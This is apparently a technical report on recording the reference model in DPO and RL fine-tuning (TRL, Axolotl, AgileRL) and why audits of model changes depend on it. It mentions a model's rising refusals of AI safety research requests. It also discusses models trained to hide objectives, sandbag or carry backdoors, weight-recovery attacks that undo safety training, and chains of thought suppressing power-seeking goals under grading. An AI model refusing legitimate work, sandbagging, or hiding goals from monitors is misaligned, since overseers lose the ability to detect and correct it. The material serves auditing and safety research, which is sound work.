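Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* for version 0.9.4 (2024) gave developers with an SFT adapter three options. They could load two copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter. They could merge the adapter into the underlying weights and train a new adapter on top. Or they could load the SFT adapter twice under different names and set `ref_adapter_name` to one of those names in the configuration. All three make the SFT model the reference. The page still gave this advice shortly before version 0.29. A developer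 who followed none of it and left `ref_model` empty would have trained against the base model, because the trainer in those versions switched the adapter off for the reference by default.

The behaviour appears to have changed with version 0.29, in early 2026. An automated summary attached to hjh0119's *bump trl to 0.29* (2026) lists `ref_adapter_name` among the settings that the new version removed. The current documentation no longer includes the three options, and it shows a script that loads a trained adapter and continues training it without specifying a reference. Read literally, the rule about "the model state before DPO training starts" means that the reference is the SFT model, including its adapter. But according to TRL's guide to adapters, the trainer "automatically uses the frozen base model as the reference". These descriptions refer to the same model when the adapter is new,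 but not when it has already been trained.

| TRL version | What the script passes | Reference when `ref_model` is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9.4 and later | A full model, no adapter | The model's state before DPO |
| 0.9.4 and later | A full model with a new adapter | The underlying model, which is also the state before DPO |
| 0.9.4 until 0.29 | A trained adapter, with a second copy named as reference | The SFT model |
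| 0.9.4 until 0.29 | A trained adapter alone | The base model, inferred from the documented fallback |
| 0.29 and later | A trained adapter alone | Probably the SFT model; the adapter guide points to the base model |

The SFT model is the more likely answer for the last row, since the description of `ref_model` belongs to the trainer itself and is more exact than the other description. TRL's guide to moving from version 0 to version 1 doesn't resolve this. It places most of the structural changes in 0.29 and lists only one changed default, which applies to two RL methods and is unrelated to the reference model. Knowing the TRL version is not always enough, either. hjh0119 proposed a change to ms-swift, a training framework built on TRL, that would restore `ref_adapter_name` there and replace TRL's own calculation of the reference probabilities. An investigator would need to read the source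 code of the installed versions.

The training log can also be checked, because TRL logs the average implicit rewards of the better and worse answers. If the reference is the same as the starting checkpoint, both rewards are zero before the first update and the standard DPO loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose the reference is the base model, and SFT raised the log-probability of a better answer by 20 and of a worse one by 15. At β = 0.1, that pair starts with implicit rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, a loss of 0.47, and a training weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. By default, TRL logs averages over every ten steps, but its default learning rate is low enough that the model should have changed little by then. Clearly non-zero rewards at the start of the log show that the reference wasn't the starting checkpoint, but they don't identify which model it was.

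The distinction could matter for safety because models often first learn to refuse during SFT. A reference without that training would give harmful answers more probability, like anchor B in the earlier example.

Sometimes the software doesn't do what its documentation describes. Nash-MD generates training answers from a blend of the current model and the reference. In *NashMD trainer sampling policy wrong*, zhourunlong reported that in TRL 0.13.0, when a run used an adapter and no `ref_model`, the trainer did not switch the adapter off, so it blended the model in training with itself. The script and settings for such a run would be identical to those for a correct one, so an auditor could detect the problem only from the library version.

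### Cached probabilities

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the reference model's probabilities for them need to be computed only once. With the setting `precompute_ref_log_probs`, TRL runs the reference model on the whole dataset before training, keeps the log-probabilities and, according to its documentation, discards the model.

For UltraFeedback, that leaves about 128,000 log-probabilities, one for each answer. DPO needs nothing else from the reference, so anyone who had them, along with the starting checkpoint, data and settings, could repeat the run without knowing which model produced them. They are much less useful to an auditor who wants the implicit reward for a new prompt, because that requires a log-probability the reference never calculated, and nobody could reconstruct the model's billions of weights from the ones it did.

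An auditor who suspects that a particular checkpoint was the reference can run it over the same answers and compare the results with the recorded numbers. A close match across thousands of answers would be strong evidence. The auditor has to process the text the same way the training run did. TRL by default cuts off each sequence after 1,024 tokens, so a candidate run on the full text would produce different totals for long answers even if it were the right model.

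Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use such a cache, because the model generates the answers during training. TRL also doesn't allow one when the dataset is streamed or when the reference model changes during the run.

### References that change during training

TRL can update the reference model at intervals, following the method that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. The option is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the default is to mix the two models' weights every 512 steps:

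$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{new}}=\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathrm{old}},\qquad \alpha=0.6$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights of the model in training and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the reference. Each update leaves 40% of the old reference in the new one, so after five updates the original weights make up about 1% of the mixture. The configuration records the mixing weight α and the interval between updates, so an investigator can tell that the reference changed and when. To rebuild any reference after the first, the investigator also needs the original reference and the trained model's weights at the exact step of each update.

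TRL's default settings make the reference model's weights hard to recover. The library saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and updates the reference every 512, so the first checkpoint comes 12 steps before the first update, and the gap widens from there. A save and an update don't fall on the same step until step 64,000. A developer could avoid this by setting the two intervals to the same number of steps.

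TRL has a second method for updating the reference model, BEMA, which uses a running average of the trained weights. In the example from Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model*, the instruction to update the reference is in separate code that the script attaches to the trainer, so an auditor who looked only at DPOConfig could wrongly conclude that the reference had stayed fixed.

DeepSeek-R1's developers repeatedly replaced the reference model while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. According to the version of their paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, they trained it for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The run therefore used 26 reference models, the first of them the base model. The paper gives the penalty coefficient β as 0.001, and Hugging Face's recipe for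 R1-style training in TRL uses the same value. On its own, that value is misleading about what constrained the model, because the penalty only discouraged drift from a model at most 400 steps old. A penalty against a fixed reference would have discouraged drift from the base model throughout the run.

Interrupting a run can also change the reference unintentionally. TRL's documentation lists the model, optimiser and learning-rate schedule as restored when a run resumes, but not the reference, so a run that had updated its reference several times could go back to the original. If a developer instead loads a half-trained checkpoint into a new script and leaves `ref_model` empty, that checkpoint becomes the reference and the penalty no longer counts any earlier drift. In a forum thread titled *PPOTrainer + LoRA and Continued Training*, a user who wanted to continue an RL run from a checkpoint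 posted code that loaded the model in training and the reference in separate steps. Such a script has the same effect if both steps load the half-trained checkpoint.

### Same name, different weights

A script may name its reference model without identifying it exactly. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to save memory by loading the reference in 8-bit precision. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of each token, and DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole answer. Errors in both directions would largely cancel, but an average bias of 0.01 per token in log-probability would add up to 3 over a 300-token answer, or 0.3 units of implicit reward at β = 0.1.

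Precision can vary without anyone choosing it. If a script gives TRL a model's name, the trainer loads the model in 32-bit precision unless the script specifies another. TRL is built on Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose standard loading function has used the precision given in the model's files since version 5. A developer who passes the training model by name but loads the reference separately may therefore get the same weights at two precisions. Merging an adapter can also introduce small differences. If the adapter was trained on a quantized model, older TRL documentation recommends restoring the underlying weights to higher precision before merging. If the developer then quantizes the merged model again, the reference is no longer numerically identical to the model that SFT produced.

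The weights behind a model name can also change. Hugging Face's loading functions accept a branch, tag or commit identifier, and use the latest state of the main branch if the script specifies none. Once a developer turns on uploading in TRL, it uploads at every save by default. If a DPO run loads its reference from a repository that an SFT run is still uploading to, the reference depends on when the DPO run started. A local folder has the same problem, because the next experiment can overwrite it.

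The library's GRPO code, which the developer winglian was revising in early 2025, reloaded the reference by name or path when a run used DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits a model across processors. If a script had changed the model after first loading it, for example by merging an adapter, the reloaded reference could lack that change. The reference would then differ from the starting checkpoint, even though the script used one name for both.

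### Axolotl and AgileRL

Axolotl is a framework that runs TRL from a configuration file. After a code change titled *feat: enable trl's autounwrap*, Axolotl passed TRL an empty reference and let TRL's own rule apply if the file specified an adapter and left `rl_adapter_ref_model` off. Otherwise, it loaded the configured model a second time as the reference. The saved file contains the model's name, the adapter setting and that option, so someone who knows the versions of both Axolotl and TRL can usually work out the reference. Without the versions, the file is ambiguous for any run that continued training an already trained adapter. The file also doesn't show what the model contained if the name points to a repository or folder that has since changed.

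AgileRL, a reinforcement learning framework that also supports DPO, has a setting called `use_separate_reference_adapter`. According to AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the setting is on by default and keeps a second adapter with frozen snapshots of the model in training. When it is off, the framework disables the adapter instead. A configuration that includes this setting shows whether the reference had an adapter, which TRL's does not. The setting does not record which state of the model the snapshots came from.

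The default reference model can change when developers move between frameworks. In version 0.2 of PyTorch's torchtune library, *disable_adapter* describes switching off the adapter so that the base model can serve as the DPO reference. A team that continued training the same SFT adapter in both frameworks could get the SFT model as the reference in AgileRL and the base model in torchtune.

A framework can also give the reference model its own options. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists a separate `--ref` group for reference models in runs that use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method, and puts DPO under the general `--model` group. In a saved PPO command, an auditor can look for the reference's settings under `--ref`, though a model name there still needs a fixed version to identify the checkpoint.

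### The minimum record

Whatever the reference model was, the record must include β and the name of the loss it belongs to. It must also include the software versions, because defaults change. Between TRL 0.9.4 and the 2026 documentation, for example, the default for cutting over-long text changed from keeping the end to keeping the beginning. The record must also include the maximum length, tokenizer and chat template (the format that turns a conversation into a single text) that the run used. TRL prepares each example with the trained model's tokenizer, so the tokenizer stored with the reference may be the wrong one.

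The record should identify the exact weights. For a public repository, it should give the commit rather than the branch. Local files need a saved copy and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does. The record should also state the numerical precision at which the program loaded the weights and whether they changed during the run. The other details to record depend on how the software supplied the reference.

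| How the run got its reference | What the record must add |
|---|---|
| Empty `ref_model`, no adapter | The starting checkpoint's exact weights, and a statement that they also served as the reference |
| Adapter switched off | The underlying model's exact weights, and a statement that the adapter was off |
| Trained adapter kept on | The underlying weights and a frozen copy of the adapter as it stood when the stage began |
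| Cached probabilities | The weights that produced them, the cached numbers, and the exact dataset they belong to |
| Reference updated during training | The first reference, the step and formula of every update, the weights that went into each one, and any restarts |
| Reduced precision | The original weights, the quantization method and its settings |
| Name, branch or path | The commit or file hash that the program found when it loaded the model |

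Most of this information fits in a few lines of text, but the weights need much more storage. A fixed reference usually adds nothing if the developer already keeps the starting checkpoint. References that change during training take more space. The 15 or so in Gorbatovski and colleagues' run of Llama-3-8B would take up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

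## Which audit findings depend on the reference model

An auditor can test whether a released model gives dangerous answers without knowing how the developer trained it. But some audit findings also depend on what training did to the model, and checking them requires an earlier model for comparison. The released weights usually don't reveal what that earlier model was, so a gap in the training record may make some findings impossible to check, possibly even for the developer.

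Each step is only partly true, and how true it is depends on the finding. The table groups some typical findings by which model weights an auditor would need.

| Finding | Weights needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The model gives harmful answers to 0.14% of dangerous requests | Released checkpoint |
| DPO cut the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.14% | Released and starting checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning taught the model something its developer didn't disclose | Released checkpoint, and the starting checkpoint or a close substitute |
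| DPO gave refusals a higher implicit reward than harmful answers | Released and anchor checkpoints |
| Training kept the model within a stated KL limit | Released and anchor checkpoints |

Where one file served as both the starting checkpoint and the anchor, an auditor who has it can check every row.

### Testing the released model

Users only ever deal with the released checkpoint, which is the best reason to doubt that the reference model matters much. If the checkpoint gives someone instructions for making a weapon, the harm is the same whichever model the KL penalty was measured from. An auditor can send it dangerous requests, try jailbreaks and count its factual errors without a second set of weights. These tests are probably the most important evidence for deciding whether a model is fit to release.

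Their weakness is that the auditor has to think of the right test and run it often enough. If a model gives harmful answers to 0.14% of dangerous requests, an auditor who sends 1,000 of them has about a one-in-four chance of seeing no harmful answer. Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two contests that show this. In one, the auditors had to uncover a model's hidden objective, which involved 52 biases, and some teams failed after tens of researcher-hours. In the other, the auditors had to work out which of five models were underperforming on purpose, and on which tasks, and they classified one of the five correctly.

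Comparing the released model with an earlier checkpoint may suggest what to test for. The objection still holds in a weaker form, though, because the auditor can confirm any finding from that comparison using the released model alone.

### What a training stage changed

A developer may claim that alignment training made a model safer, which is a stronger claim than saying the model is safe. This claim compares the model before and after training, so an auditor needs evidence about both versions.

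Suppose that anchor B from the earlier example is a base model that gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous requests. SFT turned it into A, which gives them to 1%. DPO then started from A, with A as its reference, and produced a released model that gives them to 0.14%. The developer could truthfully say that alignment training removed more than 99% of the harmful answers, but most of that reduction came from SFT. In log-odds, where the effects of successive stages add up, SFT accounts for 3.2 of the total fall of 5.2 and DPO for 2.0. An auditor who mistook the base model for DPO's starting checkpoint would credit DPO with all 5.2.

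Measuring what a DPO run changed doesn't involve the reference checkpoint. If the run had started from checkpoint A but used checkpoint B as its reference, an auditor would still compare the released model with A.

The auditor doesn't always need the starting checkpoint's weights. If the developer ran the same test before the training stage began and kept the results, the auditor can use those for that comparison. They don't help with anything that wasn't tested at the time, such as whether a newly discovered jailbreak already worked before DPO.

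### Implicit reward and KL limits

Other claims concern the training objective itself, and for these the auditor does need the anchor checkpoint. Write $s$ for the refusal and $h$ for the harmful answer. The difference between their implicit rewards is

$$r(x,s)-r(x,h)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(s\mid x)}{\pi(h\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right]$$

The first logarithm, which an auditor can measure on the released model, is about 6.6. The second is 4.6 if the reference model was A and 1.4 if it was B. At β = 0.5, the reward gap is therefore 1.0 with A and 2.6 with B. Both combinations fit the released model exactly, because the auditor has one measurement and two unknowns, the reward and the reference model.

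Without a record of the reference model, an auditor may not even be able to tell whether training favoured refusal. If a third anchor, C, gave harmful answers only 0.05% of the time, a run that used C as its reference and ended with the same released model would have rewarded the harmful answer.

| Anchor checkpoint | Anchor's rate of harmful answers | Reward gap in favour of refusal | KL divergence of the released model from the anchor |
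|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.0 | 0.006 nats |
| B | 20% | 2.6 | 0.215 nats |
| C | 0.05% | −0.5 | 0.0005 nats |

The last column gives the KL divergence on this one request, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For anchor A, the calculation is

$$0.0014\,\log\frac{0.0014}{0.01}+0.9986\,\log\frac{0.9986}{0.99}\approx 0.006$$

The released model's KL divergence from B is about 36 times its divergence from A. It is closest to C, the only anchor from which training made it more dangerous, so a small KL divergence isn't evidence of safe training.

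Suppose a developer reports that training kept the KL divergence below 0.05 nats. The released model meets that limit if the anchor was A or C, but exceeds it if the anchor was B. A model within the limit could give harmful answers up to 5.5% of the time if the anchor was A, and up to about 34% of the time if it was B. An auditor who doesn't know the anchor therefore can't tell whether the developer kept to the limit, or how well the limit would have prevented harmful answers.

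Even when the reference model is named, a reported KL divergence means little unless the report also says which prompts it was measured on. Developers usually average KL over a whole dataset. If one prompt in a thousand is a dangerous request, a divergence of 0.215 nats on those requests adds only about 0.0002 nats to the average.

Some published safety results depend on the reference checkpoint. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on how well they rank a better answer above a worse one. It scored DPO-trained models by implicit reward, so it could include them only "when the reference model is available". In one set of 100 pairs, each containing a refusal and a dangerous answer, the 70-billion-parameter tulu-2-dpo ranked the refusal higher in 82 pairs, and the DPO-trained zephyr-7b-gemma did so in 25.

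For a DPO-trained model, the benchmark score measures how the model changed relative to its reference. Lambert and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the benchmark's use when they suggest it as a quick check of a candidate model's safety behaviour, especially after DPO. Liu and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward often disagrees with the model's own probabilities, which determine what users see. An auditor interested in behaviour could rank the answers by those probabilities, without the reference model.

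### Model diffing

Model diffing means comparing a model's weights, internal activations or outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint to find out what training changed. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier and later models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences across samples for each of the first five tokens. To put this average difference into words, they mapped it to the tokens it most resembles and also used steering, which adds a multiple of it to the later model's activations while the model writes. With a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the tokens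 included "Culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with a cake-baking manual.

To see whether this would help an auditor, they tried it on 33 models fine-tuned from seven existing ones of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of the 33 themselves, on false facts. The other 13 came from earlier research. Training on bad advice had made some of those misbehave more widely, and others had been trained to conceal a word or express a love of cats. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad topic.

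| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The large gap in the table shows what an auditor gains from seeing activation differences between the two models, not the value of having the earlier checkpoint. Every question went to both models, so investigators without activation differences could still compare the earlier model's answers with the later one's. An auditor with no earlier model might do worse than the bottom row.

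The test models were also unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues found that broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no detectable trace. When they mixed the false-fact data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Alignment training is usually broad, so this method is weakest on the kind of training this report is most concerned with.

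Kocher and colleagues compared the models' outputs, which revealed more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They subtracted the earlier model's logits from the later model's at many points in ordinary text, took the 100 tokens whose logits had increased most at each point, and counted how often each token appeared among them.

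Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on an open version of the model with 52 biases, which others had built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained to hide them. Each bias is a false belief about what reward models prefer, for example that they like recipes to contain chocolate. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another bias. These tokens are good leads, but the researchers already had the list of biases. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to guess the rule and test it. The choice of text also mattered, since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

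This method ranks tokens by logit difference, which at any one point in a text equals the log of the ratio of the later model's probability for a token to the earlier model's, plus a constant that is the same for every token. If the earlier model was the reference model for the DPO run that produced the later one, this ranks tokens by the implicit reward that DPO gave them. With any other earlier checkpoint, the ranking still shows what changed between the two models, but not what DPO rewarded.

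An auditor can also compare two models without access to their logits or activations, but must still be able to run both. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a method that extracts interpretable features from activations.

An auditor can compare two models' weights without running either model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for finding signs that a model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. TRACE subtracts the weights of a "trusted base" from those of the suspect model. In the experiments, the trusted base was the instruction-tuned model that the fine-tuning started from, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than a base model in the usual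 sense. The researchers had fine-tuned copies of this model beforehand on purely harmful, purely refusing or purely benign answers, and averaged the weight changes of each kind. TRACE finds the mix of harmful and non-harmful changes that best matches the suspect model's, and its score is the harmful share of that mix.

Across 760 models whose training mixtures ranged from 0% to 100% harmful, the score ranked the models almost perfectly by harmful share, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992. The score depends on the answers in the training data, not just the prompts. When Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts and changed only whether the answers complied or refused, the models trained to comply scored higher. With 5% of prompts harmful, a randomly chosen model trained to comply outscored a randomly chosen model trained to refuse 99.8% of the time.

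TRACE did worse than chance on backdoors, where a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains a trigger phrase. It scored 0.23, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and a complete set of backdoored examples raised the score to 0.72. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. A method that works well on supervised fine-tuning may not work on a training stage with a KL penalty.

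### Using the wrong earlier checkpoint

When an auditor compares weights with the wrong checkpoint, simple arithmetic gives the error:

$$\theta_{\text{released}}-\theta_{\text{wrong}}=(\theta_{\text{released}}-\theta_{\text{start}})+(\theta_{\text{start}}-\theta_{\text{wrong}})$$

The difference between the trained model and the auditor's reference is the sum of two terms. The first is the change the auditor wants to measure, and the second is the difference between the true starting checkpoint and the reference, which the comparison wrongly includes in the effect of the training stage under audit. The same sum holds for log-probabilities. How much harm this does depends on which term has the larger effect on what the auditor measures.

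Minder and colleagues tested a case where the choice of reference model made very little difference. They took ten of the models they had fine-tuned on false facts from a Qwen3 and a Llama 3.2 chat model, and compared each with the base model instead of the chat model. The difference therefore also included all the training that had turned the base model into a chat model. The false facts showed up less strongly, but the investigator's grades didn't change significantly. An auditor looking for a narrow, recent piece of fine-tuning can apparently use an earlier version of the model as the reference.

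The result probably doesn't carry over to the reverse case, where the stage under audit is broad preference training and the wrong checkpoint comes from before a narrow medical fine-tune. The extra term was harmless because chat training leaves a faint trace. In the reverse case, the medical material would dominate the comparison, and the auditor could easily conclude that preference training had put it there.

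The best-documented damage comes from adapters, which are weight differences that must be added to the right model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) combined four public adapters with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the result scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a fifth adapter lowered the score to 38.1%. Its public page described it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. An auditor who relied on the page might blame the adapter's training data for the drop.

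Aharon and colleagues attribute the fall to the mismatch. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same adapter on Llama 3, the model it was made for. The adapter was also far larger than the others, with a total size of 46 against at most 17, so it might have harmed mathematical performance on any base model.

A quick behavioural check, which compared next-token probabilities with and without each adapter on ten short prompts, didn't catch the mismatched adapter. Its KL divergence was 0.10, well within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the four good ones. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are similar enough that the model still wrote coherent text, and only the name in the configuration file revealed the mismatch.

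Such mix-ups would be easy to make. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and sampled 80 of the results. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model from the one searched for. Many of those 41 presumably work well on the model they list, so the figure shows how often a search returns adapters for the wrong base model, not how often the records are false.

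### Recovering the earlier weights

If the developer published an adapter separately, an auditor who has the underlying model can recover the earlier model by leaving the adapter off. The remaining step in the argument, that nobody can work out the earlier model from the released one, is therefore wrong in this case.

In theory, an auditor could also recover the reference model's probabilities by inverting the closed-form optimum: divide the released model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescale them. But this requires the exact reward function and a training run that reached its optimum. It would also recover only probabilities, which don't determine a unique set of weights.

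Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered actual weights in a case that looks much harder. After a developer merges a LoRA adapter into a model, the file stores only the sum of each original weight and the adapter's change to it. But a LoRA adapter can make only a restricted kind of change to a weight matrix, called a low-rank change. If several models come from the same original, their versions of a given weight matrix all equal the same unknown matrix plus a different low-rank one.

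The method first estimates the original model by averaging the fine-tuned models. It subtracts this estimate from each fine-tuned model and keeps only the strongest low-rank part of the difference as an estimate of that model's adapter. It then subtracts each adapter estimate from its model, averages the results to get a better estimate of the original, and repeats.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of Mistral-7B from eight DPO-trained versions, with a typical squared error of about $10^{-22}$ per weight, compared with $10^{-10}$ for using one of the fine-tuned models in place of the original. The calculation takes under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. If those runs had each trained a new adapter and used TRL's default reference, the recovered weights would be the reference checkpoint as well as the starting one. The paper presents the method as an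 attack because it could give someone a model from before its safety training, so a developer may not welcome an auditor who tries it.

The method needs several siblings, but a developer often releases only one model from a given starting checkpoint. It also requires that the models were fine-tuned with LoRA. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely, so any earlier weights plus some difference would equal the released ones. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved. An auditor with a single, fully fine-tuned model has to find the earlier checkpoint rather than calculate it, either from the developer's records or by testing candidates for shared ancestry.

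## Tracing the cause of a model failure through earlier checkpoints

An incident investigation starts from something a model did and works back through the model's lineage, which is the graph of earlier models, data and training steps that produced it. An investigator can use the lineage to find the stage that introduced a fault, rerun that stage without the fault to check the explanation, and list other models the fault may have reached. An unrecorded reference model could undermine any of these steps. Nobody has publicly blamed an unrecorded reference model for the incidents below, which involve other difficulties in tracing a model's ancestry.

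METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, wants outside researchers to investigate such failures, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They should try to trace the behaviour to the reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. METR also suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. An ablation requires retraining, so somebody must still have the checkpoint from which that training stage began and, if the stage used a KL penalty, the anchor checkpoint too.

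### From a failure to a stage

The simplest way to find the stage that introduced a failure is to run the same test on each saved checkpoint in order and look for the first that fails. Anyone can do this with OLMo 2 1B, because AI2 released a checkpoint from every stage. If the SFT model passes and the DPO model fails, the DPO stage is the most likely cause. Within a long run, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half the run and repeat. Searching a thousand checkpoints this way takes only about ten tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

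This method finds when the fault became visible, but its cause may be older. SFT could leave a tendency too weak for the test to catch, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen it. Even within a single stage, the cause could be any of several inputs, including the starting weights, data, reward, settings and any anchor.

Sometimes the cause of a failure is in the training data. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a rise in refusals when people asked for help with AI safety research. The company traced the rise to an imbalance between existing training datasets, an explanation that does not depend on a reference model. It also showed that certain stylistic features of a prompt made refusal more likely.

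Once investigators find the cause, they look for other models it may have affected. A fault in a checkpoint can spread to models that developers trained from it, merged with it, or trained on its outputs. It can also spread to a model that started from a different checkpoint but used the faulty one as its anchor. Investigators will miss that model if the records list only starting checkpoints. A fault in a grader or training environment can even affect models with no common ancestor.

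### A fault in the anchor checkpoint

A KL penalty can preserve a fault because it discourages every departure from the reference model, including improvements. If a harmful answer and a refusal receive the same reward, the optimal trained model is exactly as likely as the reference model to choose the harmful answer over the refusal. This could easily happen with a rare fault that the reward was never designed to detect. Training on other tasks might weaken the fault, but the penalty would pull the model back towards it.

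When the anchor is also the starting checkpoint, an investigator who tests that checkpoint will find the fault there. The fault is harder to trace when the two are different checkpoints. Suppose training starts from A in the earlier example, with its 1% rate of harmful answers, but uses B, with its 20% rate, as the anchor. With the same reward and β = 0.5, the trained model gives harmful answers 3.3% of the time at the optimum. This is more than three times the starting model's rate, even though the reward favoured refusal throughout.

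An investigator who didn't know about B would find a good starting checkpoint and a sound reward, and would probably then look for a problem in the data. The increase might be smaller in a real run, because training would stop before reaching the optimum.

### Rerunning the stage

A rerun is strong evidence about a suspected cause only if nothing else changes. Suppose the original run used checkpoint B as both its starting point and its anchor, and a bug in the grader reduced the reward advantage of refusal from 1.5 to 1. The investigator fixes the bug and trains again, but the record identifies the checkpoint only as "the SFT model", and the investigator picks checkpoint A instead.

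| Run | Anchor | Reward advantage of refusal | Harmful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bug | B | 1 | 3.3% |
| Bug fixed, correct anchor | B | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| Bug fixed, wrong anchor | A | 1.5 | 0.05% |
| Bug left in, wrong anchor | A | 1 | 0.14% |

The investigator would see harmful answers fall from 3.3% to 0.05% and conclude that the bug had caused nearly all of them. With the correct anchor, more than a third of the harmful answers would have remained after the bug was fixed. The apparent improvement is 4.2 in log-odds, of which the bug accounts for 1.0 and the change of anchor for 3.2. If the anchors were swapped, the rate would rise from 0.14% to 1.2%, and fixing the bug would seem to have made the model worse.

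An investigator who can't identify the original anchor can still estimate the effect of the bug by running the stage twice with the same substitute, once with the bug and once without. In the table, the odds of a harmful answer differ by a factor of about 2.7 between the last two rows, the same as between the first two. This comparison doesn't explain why the original model failed as often as it did, and it requires a second training run. The two factors also match exactly only at the optimum. Real reinforcement learning adds random variation from the answers the model happens to sample, so one run of each kind might not be enough.

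### Chains of thought that graders could read

OpenAI reran part of its training in 2026 after finding an error in how it had scored its models. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of misbehaviour. They usually try to avoid basing rewards on it, because a model penalised for what it writes there could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

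OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes an error in the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Some of the language models that graded answers during reinforcement learning could also read the chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of the paper, assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

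OpenAI then asked whether the error had made the models' reasoning a less reliable guide to their behaviour. Graders' access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores. The monitorability score, which separately measures how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the monitorability score was unaffected.

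The evidence for GPT-5.4 Thinking is weaker in one respect, because a score could stay steady during a single run even if the error had a small harmful effect that other training offset. A rerun shows more directly what would have happened without the error. But it can reveal only the changes that its test measures, and Redwood Research doubts that the monitorability score would catch everything that matters.

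Redwood Research gave the example of a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a worse grade each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while still having them, and its reasoning would otherwise look the same. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the error suppressed this kind of evidence. It mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought the investigation had removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models.

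The review gives 0.1% of 1.5% as 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000. On Redwood Research's rough guess of ten trillion tokens for the whole run, that is still about 150 million tokens. The correction weakens but does not remove the worry that even a tiny share of such a large run could exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on the subject. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood Research found these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but thought that rare admissions of bad goals might respond to training at a different speed.

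Redwood Research also pointed out that OpenAI sometimes uses outputs from earlier models for the SFT of later ones, so a later model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor even if no grader ever saw its own chains of thought. Rerunning the training with a corrected grader but the same SFT data would leave any inherited effect in both versions, so comparing them would not reveal it. A commenter on the review suggested that training on written-out reasoning could do harm even when the earlier model had no such fault, by teaching the later model that its reasoning should look nice. If so, finding the fault in an earlier model would not prove that the later one inherited it.

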